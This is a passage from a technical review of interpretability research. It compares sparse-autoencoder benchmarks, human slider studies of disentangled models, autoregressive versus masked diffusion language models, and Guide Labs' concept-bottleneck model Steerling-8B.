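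Ordinary probing did better. Its rank correlation with the dictionary's true quality was 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts involving features the autoencoders were expected to learn. However, on the easiest tasks almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though they differed considerably in how well they matched the true features. Chanin could not check automated descriptions or the editing test this way, because both need real language.

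Researchers usually want to compare autoencoders that differ only slightly, so Chanin also trained four variants of one design, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Most of this work used a single language model, Gemma-2-2B. If a benchmark cannot rank two similar autoencoders on one model, a small difference in scores between a language model and an image generator is very weak evidence that one is easier to interpret.

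### Four claims that one score cannot cover

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in an October 2026 survey that studies of sparse autoencoders often disagree because they test different claims. A study may test whether the method recovers known features, whether a description of a feature is accurate, whether the model uses the feature in its computation, or whether the feature is useful for some task. Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another.

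Whether it helps to strengthen or remove a feature depends on the task. Strengthening a feature for the language of a text helps someone who wants the model to answer in French, while removing it helps a search engine find relevant documents in any language. In one steering benchmark, directions computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers, so the sparse autoencoder may not have caused the whole gap. Results can also vary widely with the prompt within one model. In another study, a method for classifying sentiment gained 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another.

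The survey recommends starting with a supervised probe when the target is already known, and using sparse autoencoders mainly to discover features nobody has listed. A comparison on data with known true factors falls under the first case.

### Letting people move the latent variables

Automated scores are proxies for human understanding, which researchers can also measure directly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a control, usually a slider, for each of a model's latent variables. Participants saw the model's current output next to a target that the same model had generated from other settings. They tried to match the target and could skip it if they were still stuck after 30 or 45 seconds.

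The researchers used the datasets dSprites, Sinelines (simple curves) and MNIST (handwritten digits). All the models in the table had five latent variables. For dSprites and Sinelines, one set of sliders controlled the true factors. DCI is the disentanglement score from earlier sections. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Data | Model | DCI | Share of targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
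| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Plain autoencoder | – | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | Variational autoencoder | – | 0.40 | 5.9 |
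| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 0.73 | 3.4 |

On the artificial data, people did better with more disentangled models, though even with the true factors they matched only 75 to 83 per cent of targets. On digits, the best model was a β-TCVAE with an extra variable trained on labels to represent the digit. A β-TCVAE is a variational autoencoder that penalises statistical dependence between its latent variables. Participants who thought aloud said this model was easy to understand because they could choose the number. With the plain autoencoder, they tended to move sliders at random and watch whether the match improved.

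InfoGAN is a GAN trained to make some of its latent variables recoverable from the picture, so the digit results offer a small comparison between families. They don't support a ranking, because InfoGAN's score differs from those of the ordinary variational autoencoder and the β-TCVAE by roughly 0.1, which is about the standard error of a difference between two models. That error is large because each model had 15 participants, whose results varied widely. For the digits, the researchers also excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets, which probably makes the harder models look better.

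The choice of task also affected the result. Ross and colleagues tried a simpler test in which people looked at example outputs and guessed whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, participants were right 81 per cent of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. Those who thought aloud matched the shapes by eye without working out what the variable meant.

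The slider task works only for models that generate something and have few variables. It cannot test a joint-embedding predictor without a decoder, and nobody could use a separate slider for each of the thousands of activations in a language model. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) relays the advice to combine the slider task with other methods, especially on real data. Voynov and Babenko's assessors and the participants in Kwon and colleagues' study answered different questions, so their scores are not comparable with those from the slider task.

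### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers could compare all five families on pictures that a program renders from a list of true factors. A fair test would then need the following:

1. Networks of similar size, trained on the same pictures with similar amounts of computation and several random seeds.
2. The same tools for every network, with equal numbers of labels and equal effort spent on tuning.
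3. An untrained copy of each network, scored in the same way.
4. An intervention on each variable that the tools identify, followed by a measurement of all the true factors in the output.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks because the networks have different numbers of candidate variables. Suppose there are 200 labelled pictures, half of them with a red object, and every candidate variable is a coin toss unrelated to colour. The best of 10 variables will match the labels on about 55 per cent of the pictures. The best of 73,728, the size of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma, will match on about 65 per cent. Researchers therefore have to choose the variable on one set of pictures and score it on another.

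The tool may also miss a concept that the network represents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised dictionaries, which are built with knowledge of the relevant concepts. If the supervised dictionary finds an object's position and the sparse autoencoder doesn't, the network represents the position but the sparse autoencoder missed it.

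Steering along a feature's direction leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, but replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction also deletes whatever the dictionary missed, which alone might change the output.

Even a clean edit can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which direction a varies with a concept but has no effect on the output, while direction b affects the output but is normally inactive. Suppose a is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is normally 0 in both cases. Copying the value along the diagonal between a and b from an input with the concept to one without it changes both a and b from 0 to 0.5. The output changes because b is now active, although the model never uses b for this concept. Checking whether the edited activations resemble any that occur naturally would reveal the problem.

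Existing comparisons meet some of these conditions. In one of the earliest, *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on the same rendered pictures. The method with the lowest combined score on five disentanglement metrics looked like one of the most promising when they changed its latent variables and inspected the resulting pictures.

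| Comparison | True factors known? | Networks matched? | Same tool? | Untrained network? | Intervention? | More than one family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Judged by eye | No |
| Ross and colleagues, dSprites and Sinelines | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, by participants | No |
| Ross and colleagues, digits | No | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, by participants | Yes |
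| Heap and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Korznikov and colleagues, language models | No | Yes | Yes | No, random features instead | Yes | No |
| Klindt and colleagues, photographs | Human labels only | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these comparisons meets every condition, and the only one that compares model families has too few participants to detect a difference between them. The effect of prediction order is easier to isolate because researchers can vary the order within a single kind of network.

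## Does the order of prediction matter? Evidence from matched networks

An autoregressive model writes the probability of a text as a product that runs from the first token to the last, but the chain rule holds in any order. For two quantities a and b,

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

and a text of n tokens has n! such products. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and the street is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of the others. One model draws the weather first and then the street. Another draws the street first (wet with probability 0.34) and then the weather (rain with probability 0.79 if the street is wet and 0.05 if it is dry). Both produce the same records, although wet streets do not cause rain.

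A perfect left-to-right fit is no evidence that earlier tokens caused later ones. In a detective story, for example, the murderer's identity shapes the clues on the first page, even if the murderer is named only on the last page.

The order can still matter for a network with limited size and data, because some of these products are easier to learn or to correct. If the climate changes and it rains on 60 per cent of days, only one number has to change in the model that starts with the weather. In the model that starts with the street, all three numbers have to change, including the probability of rain given a wet street, which rises from 0.79 to 0.93.

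### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a noise level t between 0 and 1, and each token has probability t of being replaced with a mask marker. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the original tokens at the masked positions. In "the cat sat", an autoregressive model always predicts "cat" from "the", while a masked diffusion model predicts it from "the", "sat", both or neither, depending on which tokens are masked.

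A masked diffusion model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, and a separate rule chooses which positions to fill next. The choice of rule can greatly affect accuracy. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 800 school mathematics problems to one such model, Dream-7B. It solved 8 per cent when it filled positions in random order, and 56 and 59 per cent under two rules that first fill the positions where the model is most confident.

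Masked diffusion models have no compressed latent code. Their partly masked texts correspond to the noisy copies in an image diffusion model, and each has as many positions as the original text. A difference between a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive one therefore cannot come from a bottleneck. But the order of prediction may not be the only cause, because the training objective also differs and each position can usually use the text on both sides.

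### Guide Labs' case against left-to-right prediction

Guide Labs, a company that designs language models to be interpretable, chose masked diffusion for its model Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this choice.

**A trained "no information" baseline.** To measure how much an input token mattered, one can remove it and see how far the output moves:

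αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without token i)

Here ℓ is the logit of the output token, the score that the model later converts into a probability. Ordinary autoregressive training never includes texts with gaps, so the second term may only reflect the network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar input. A masked diffusion model sees such texts throughout training. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, but it favours masking, which does not require diffusion. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work obtained the same baseline by fine-tuning with masks, although they expect weaker guarantees when the constraints are added after pretraining.

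Concepts usually span several tokens, and a diffusion model can predict several at once, so an intervention can act on a whole phrase. But the loss scores each masked token separately, given the visible ones. Suppose the context makes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. If the model fills both positions in the same step, sampling each independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". To coordinate the two words, it has to fill one position before the other.

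When someone strengthens a concept, a diffusion model can express it wherever in the text it fits best, while an autoregressive model can only fill the next position. Steerling-8B has this freedom only in part. It divides the sequence into blocks and fills positions in any order within a block, but it completes the blocks from left to right so that it can reuse stored computations from earlier text, as autoregressive models do.

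Madsen and colleagues also mention failures of autoregressive models, such as poor performance on tasks that require backtracking through a graph, but these concern ability rather than interpretability. Their own scaling experiments included autoregressive models with a built-in layer of named concepts, and those models' interpretability scores also improved with size.

### One circuit in two directions

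Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, made the most closely matched comparison of the two designs. They trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion transformers, with one to three layers, on the same web text, using the same architecture and training recipe. Only the objective and the direction of attention differed.

They studied induction, which means copying the token that followed the same context earlier. For example, after one mention of "Mrs Dalloway", a second "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" likely. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so only the repetition could help predict the tokens. The induction score is how much the log-probability of the correct token rises compared with a sequence that has no repeat.

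| Two-layer model | Nearby context available | Induction score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Left | 3.46 |
| Masked diffusion | Left | 2.23 |
| Masked diffusion | Left and right | 4.39 |

The autoregressive model's gain of 3.46 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 32. For the diffusion model, the factor was about 9 with the left-hand neighbours alone and about 81 with both sides. Its advantage came from the extra context, since it did worse than the autoregressive model when both had the same context, perhaps because its training covers so many patterns of missing tokens.

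In both designs, induction appeared abruptly during training and required at least two layers. Earlier research had traced the autoregressive circuit to attention heads, which move information between positions. A head in an early layer records, at each position, which token came before. A later head attends to a position where that recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

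The diffusion model cannot use the current token to search, because every gap contains the same mask marker. Catruna and Radoi found that one first-layer head records the left neighbour and another the right neighbour. Second-layer heads match the gap's neighbours with those in the earlier passage and copy the answer. Disabling either of the main first-layer heads lowered the score by 1.6 to 3.3 nats in all six models they analysed.

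They also tested cases where the two pathways favoured different answers, with one earlier passage matching only the left neighbour of the gap and another matching only the right. The models gave both answers nearly equal probability, and disabling one of the first-layer heads shifted the prediction towards the other pathway's answer. The diffusion circuit has more parts than the autoregressive one, but the same methods were enough to trace it.

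The diffusion models also learned to represent the fraction of the text that is masked, which is not given in their input. After the first attention layer, a linear probe could read this fraction from a single position, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.91. When Catruna and Radoi copied the corresponding direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model's prediction became less certain. The change averaged about 40 per cent of the difference in certainty between the two texts, but ranged from 13 to 88 per cent. Training a network to fill in masked text can thus produce a hidden variable that the network uses, as can training it to predict the next token.

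These networks had no feed-forward layers, and random tokens are very different from prose. The study shows that any-order training does not make this mechanism unreadable, but it cannot show how the designs compare in a large model.

### What changes when a language model becomes a diffusion model

Larger matched pairs exist because engineers often make a diffusion model by further training an autoregressive one. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the diffusion models made from them, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B respectively.

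A model can solve two of the four tasks from the preceding text. In one, it works out which of several people in a short story received something, and in the other, it names a year later than a given one. The remaining two tasks constrain the whole answer. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. In infilling, it writes a missing passage that fits the text on both sides.

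For each task, the researchers took 500 examples that both models in a pair had solved. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 that contributed most. The average layer in the table is weighted by these contributions.

| Task | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Average layer | Accuracy, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.96 → 0.90 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.97 → 0.88 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
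| Later year | 0.96 → 0.92 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.24 → 0.48 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.63 → 0.75 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On the globally constrained tasks, the diffusion models did better and shifted most of their computation to early layers. On the other tasks, they did slightly worse and kept more of the original depth profile. Disabling the early-layer structures reduced Countdown accuracy much more than disabling matched random or late-layer structures, so the shift is not merely a product of the scoring method.

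The reuse of individual connections followed a less clear pattern. Between Qwen2.5 and Dream, the overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all those in either model's set) was 0.008 on Countdown but 0.225 on infilling, slightly more than the 0.193 on the recipient task. Although the overlap on the recipient task was small, disabling the shared connections cut accuracy to 28 per cent, while disabling an equal number of others left it at about 92 per cent.

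Kong and colleagues also found that the important components of the autoregressive models were more sharply specialised. This bears more directly on readability than a circuit's depth does, because a circuit in layer 5 is not inherently harder to understand than one in layer 17. They tested specialisation by multiplying each component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. In Qwen2.5, one attention head strongly favoured the name "Dan", while Dream's high-scoring components favoured proper nouns such as "Kremlin", or a broad range of digits. On infilling, a measure of how decisively components favour particular tokens was 3.05 for Qwen2.5 and 0.04 for Dream. LLaMA-2's components were already diffuse on that task, so the second pair of models differed less.

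This result favours autoregressive models, because a component that responds to one thing is easier to label than a group of components that share a function. But part of the contrast may come from the tool, which describes activations in terms of output tokens. On Countdown, Dream does much of its computation in layers far from the output, where a component could be specialised in a way that matches no token. This cannot explain the whole contrast, which also appeared on the recipient task, where the circuits were at similar depths. On that task, a measure of how strongly components amplify a name was about 0.9 in both autoregressive models, 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA.

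The cause of the change is also unclear. Conversion to diffusion introduced new training data, a new objective and a new way of generating text at the same time, and Kong and colleagues do not attribute the differences to any one of these.

### Steering at every step

Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with the same data and dictionary size on Dream, on Qwen2.5-7B and on another pair, LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. They then steered each model along a feature's direction while it continued a neutral opening such as "Once upon a time". Their overall score is

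S = C + 0.3 × P

where C is the increase in a concept score for the text and P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is. P is negative when steering makes the text less fluent.

For Dream, they trained one autoencoder on activations at masked positions and another on activations at visible positions. The table gives C and S for the first pair of models:

| Layer | C: Qwen | C: Dream, masked | C: Dream, visible | S: Qwen | S: Dream, masked | S: Dream, visible |
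|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream had the best overall score at every layer except 14, where Qwen led. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models, with the largest gains in the deepest layers. They report the same for LLaDA.

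The C columns show that, up to layer 14, steering added about as much of the concept to Qwen's text as to Dream's, and sometimes more. Dream's lead in the early layers came from a smaller loss of fluency. Both Dream autoencoders clearly beat Qwen on the concept only at layer 27.

The researchers also added the direction to Qwen only once, in a single left-to-right pass, but added it to Dream at every position in each of 30 denoising steps. If the change did not influence a word at one step, it could still do so later while that word was masked. Dream could also place a word related to the concept wherever it fitted best, which is the benefit Guide Labs expects from generating words in any order. The experiment does not separate these explanations from the possibility that Dream's features are cleaner. A small lead at one layer means little in any case, given the weaknesses of sparse-autoencoder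 scores.

### Story openings and reversed facts

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for the same number of steps. The autoregressive model learned faster and began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. Among 1,000 generated stories, 99.8 per cent of those from the autoregressive model began with "Once". The diffusion model often started in the middle of a scene and made more grammatical mistakes. The diffusion model also had about a third more parameters and used a different sampling method, and the study ran each model with only one random seed. The study compared the text the models produced and did not examine their internal variables.

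The reversal curse is a better-known difference in ability. An autoregressive model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*" often cannot answer who directed *A Journey through Time*. Left-to-right training on that sentence teaches the network to predict the film from the director, not the reverse. The joint distribution determines both conditional probabilities, but a network that has learned one does not automatically compute the other.

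Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested several ways to avoid the problem. Their models learned most facts in both directions and a few in the forward direction only, and the test asked for those few in reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sets of facts:

| Training | Simple artificial facts | Comparisons of nonsense words | Fictional celebrities |
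|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Filling gaps, with attention to both sides | 100 | 60.2 | 86.4 |
| Left-to-right, with a masked copy first | 99.5 | 16.7 | 45.0 |

In the last method, each example contains a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. The network still predicts from left to right, but it must use the copy to predict the missing words. Left-to-right prediction therefore does not rule out reversal, which depends on whether training ever requires the network to predict the director from the film. When the researchers never masked the directors or their counterparts in the other datasets, accuracy fell to zero under both gap-filling methods.

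Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that a network that can answer in both directions has a single representation of the fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. If the network used a standard operation to reverse facts, the difference between the two sets of activations should have a recognisable direction, but a linear probe could not distinguish it from the difference between certain other pairs of facts. The network seems to store two entries, although a nonlinear link between them remains possible. Editing one entry might therefore leave the other unchanged.

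*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, by Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), places more emphasis on what the two directions share. It proves, under stated assumptions, that part of each training step on the forward fact also lowers the loss on the reverse fact, because the two share some weights. Experiments with LLaDA and Dream showed the predicted signs. The two accounts are compatible, since shared weights can help in both directions without producing a single variable that a probe could find.

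### Predicting the data from the label

The chain rule offers another way to answer a reversed question. A model that predicts films from directors could try every director and choose the one that makes the film most probable, after weighting by how common each director is. Generative classifiers do this with labels. They learn p(x | y), the probability of the data x given a label y, and choose the label with the largest p(x | y) · p(y), whereas an ordinary classifier learns p(y | x) directly. If the label stands for a cause of the data, the generative classifier predicts the effect from the cause.

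*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) examines whether this changes which features a classifier relies on. A shortcut is a feature that usually accompanies the label without defining it. For example, very few blond people in one collection of celebrity photographs are men, so a classifier can do well on average by treating "man" as evidence against blond hair, but it then fails on blond men. Measuring accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst reveals this kind of failure.

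The paper's cleanest test used online comments, some of them toxic, and a single autoregressive architecture. Placing the label after the comment trains the network to predict the text and then the label from the text, whereas placing it before trains the network to predict the text from the label.

| What the network learns | Average accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
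| Text, then label from text | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Text from label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Moving one token from the end to the beginning raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points and lowered average accuracy by 12. The middle row shows that learning to write comments does not by itself explain the result. Li and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier soon becomes confident on examples where the shortcut works and then has little left to learn from them, while a generative classifier still has to account for the rest of the text.

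A simplified case shows when this helps. Let the label y be +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, and a shortcut equals a constant times y in 90 per cent of cases and the same constant times −y in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each feature by its average difference between the classes divided by its variance. With unlimited data, a typical core feature contributes 1/σ² to the decision, while the shortcut contributes 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.2. If σ is 0.15, the core feature contributes 44 and determines almost every prediction. If σ is 0.6, it contributes only 2.8, and the classifier mislabels about 37 per cent of the cases where the shortcut is misleading.

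In simulations with these two features and many irrelevant ones, Li and colleagues found that the generative method did much better than logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, on misleading cases at σ = 0.15, but worse on both kinds of case at σ = 0.6. The generative direction favours features that are consistent within a class, which need not be the causes.

The comments also show that the direction of prediction is separate from the direction of causation. People read the comments before labelling them, so in that sense the text caused the label, but predicting the text from the label still reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

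Other evidence suggests that the benefit may depend on the kind of model and the kind of shift. *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) builds a classifier from an autoregressive image generator that works from coarse to fine. On ordinary photographs of 100 kinds of object, the classifier labelled 89.3 per cent correctly, close to the 90.3 per cent of a diffusion-based classifier. On sketches, its accuracy was 34.0 per cent, against 53.7 for the diffusion model and 50.3 for ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model is robust because it was trained on noisy images, not because of the generative objective.

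Their autoregressive classifier did have an advantage for explanation. Because it computes an exact probability for each image token r, they could measure how strongly each part of a picture supports a label y:

log [p(r | coarser scales, y) / p(r | coarser scales)]

This takes two passes through the network. A diffusion classifier has no exact probabilities and typically needs dozens or hundreds of passes to estimate how well a label fits. The researchers checked the explanations by adding or removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how the prediction changed. The method slightly outperformed two standard tools, LIME and SHAP, but only after the researchers fine-tuned the model to rely more on labels. Before that, LIME was clearly better. Guide Labs' argument that left-to-right models lack a natural baseline for removing an input does not apply to this kind of explanation, because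 it compares predictions with and without the label and leaves the picture intact.

### Readability or ability

Apart from these explanations, the work on generative classifiers concerns what their predictions depend on. A classifier that relies less on shortcuts may have internal variables closer to the true factors, but Li and colleagues did not look for such variables. The accuracy gains on Countdown and reversed facts, and the use of context on both sides in induction, are also differences in ability, and a network could have all of these properties and still be hard to interpret.

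There is less evidence on readability, and it does not favour diffusion models. Researchers traced induction in both designs, and Kong and colleagues found sharper specialisation in the autoregressive models. The evidence that diffusion models are easier to steer is stronger, though repeated interventions may account for some or all of that advantage. Diffusion models also have a trained baseline for missing tokens, which helps explain their outputs, but masks can provide one in other models too.

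None of these language-model comparisons changed only the order of prediction. A direct test would train two networks on the same text with the same one-sided attention, one predicting the text forwards and the other backwards or in a fixed shuffled order. It would then search both networks for the same variables.

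## Does a built-in layer of named concepts help?

The bottleneck in a variational autoencoder limits how much information the latent variables carry, but training determines what they mean. With a concept bottleneck layer, people set the meanings in advance. They choose a list of concepts, label examples with them, and train a separate internal variable to track each concept. This kind of layer can be added to either an autoregressive model or a diffusion model.

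### From classifiers to generators

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. One part of the network turns an input x into a list of concept scores c, and a second part predicts the label y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

A bird classifier might first score concepts such as "black wings" and "hooked beak", and then use those scores to predict the species. One training loss compares the scores with human labels, and another compares the predicted species with the true one. If the step from scores to species is linear, it computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, so a user can calculate how much "black wings" counted towards "crow". The user can also correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

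A short list of concepts may be enough to tell birds apart, but not to draw one. Madsen and colleagues describe how Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models in 2024 by adding unlabelled variables u for whatever the named concepts leave out:

x → (c, u) → y

An extra loss pushes the vectors for u to be perpendicular to those for c, so that the two sets carry different information. The generator can then produce details that nobody listed, but its output no longer depends only on named concepts.

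### Leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose crows and ravens both have the label "black wings", but the network gives crows a score of 0.9 and ravens a score of 0.8. If the final layer multiplies this score by 20 when it computes the logit for "crow", the logit is 2 higher for crows than for ravens, which raises the odds of "crow" about sevenfold. The wing score helps the network tell the species apart, although a person reading it would see only that both birds have black wings.

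Leakage can arise when the loss for the final prediction also adjusts the concept scores, because any useful information in the scores lowers that loss. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor and the final layer separately, and gave the final layer the true concept labels as input. The final layer therefore never learns to use the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

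Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its calculated effect on the output could still be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the calculated effect to match the actual effect of changing the variable, from semantic faithfulness, which requires the name to describe what the variable encodes.

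### Inside Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the design to a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the linear layer that computes the logits. At each position, the transformer produces a final activation h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the module rewrites as

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has its own vector, which the module multiplies by a score between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts. The third part, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute at each position.

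Because the next layer is linear, the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

where w is the vector of weights for y. The first two terms break down further into one contribution per concept. If a concept for tenancy law has a score of 0.5, and the dot product of its vector with the weights for "landlord" is 4, it adds 2 to the logit of "landlord".

The labels came from an automated system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and clustering and filtering reduced the tags to the list of named concepts. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages, totalling about 1.5 trillion tokens.

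The researchers checked the names by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking how well several candidate names fitted. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar concepts, included as distractors, averaged 2.72. This suggests that Atlas's names suit the text they came from, but the ratings don't test what Steerling's internal variables encode.

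The main training objective combines four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model restores masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the scores with Atlas's labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − ∏(1 − score). Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give 0.75.
- The reconstruction loss trains u to equal h minus the named part computed from the true labels.
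- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u.

The reconstruction loss makes the unnamed concepts encode everything the labels leave out. The independence loss penalizes overlap between the unnamed and named concepts, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if k is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and u is always k², their covariance is zero although k completely determines u. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is appropriate because the final layer is also linear. The linear measure protects the calculation of contributions, but the unnamed concepts may still encode a named concept in another form.

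To limit leakage, training at first computed k from the true labels instead of the predicted scores. It gradually reduced this substitution to half of cases, and then to none in a second stage. In an experiment on a smaller model, phasing out the substitution completely during the first stage made the concepts' vectors match their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.7. Evidently, the language loss can make named variables match their names less closely. The full model was also training without the substitution by the end, and Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability measures do not directly test for leakage.

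### What the module costs

For a fixed list of concepts, the module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, from about 89 per cent when the rest of the network has 10 million parameters to about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Any loss of performance is harder to measure. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the module at three sizes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without the module throughout training, especially in the larger models.

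In the later study, Madsen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to four families of models: autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without the module. In the autoregressive models, ten times as much compute reduced the validation loss by about 13 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. In the diffusion models, it reduced the loss by about 11 and 15 per cent. The module therefore did not slow improvement with scale. The researchers attribute the steeper fall with the module to the smallest models, where the module takes up most of the parameters and makes performance unusually poor, so the difference isn't evidence that the module helps. They conclude that interpretability carries a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale.

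At full size, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with a mean of 57.8 for six open models from other organisations, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It scored higher than LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) but well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4.

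Steerling's base result is respectable given the compute difference, but the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling's early weaknesses on masking too much of the text and on a shortage of mathematics and code, neither of which involves the module. Comparing Steerling with other organisations' models therefore cannot isolate how much the module reduces performance.

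### The scaling study of both designs

The researchers also tracked four interpretability measures. Besides the concept and independence losses, they used:

- **Concept contribution**, the share of the logit that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, with every term counted as positive.
- **Concept alignment**, which starts from the tokens that a named concept's vector promotes most. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name and description.

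All four improved with compute in both designs. The table compares the values the fitted curves predict at Steerling's compute budget with those measured in Steerling before instruction tuning.

| Measure | Better when | Autoregressive, predicted | Diffusion, predicted | Steerling-8B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.55 | 2.16 | 1.55 |
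| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 4.20 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

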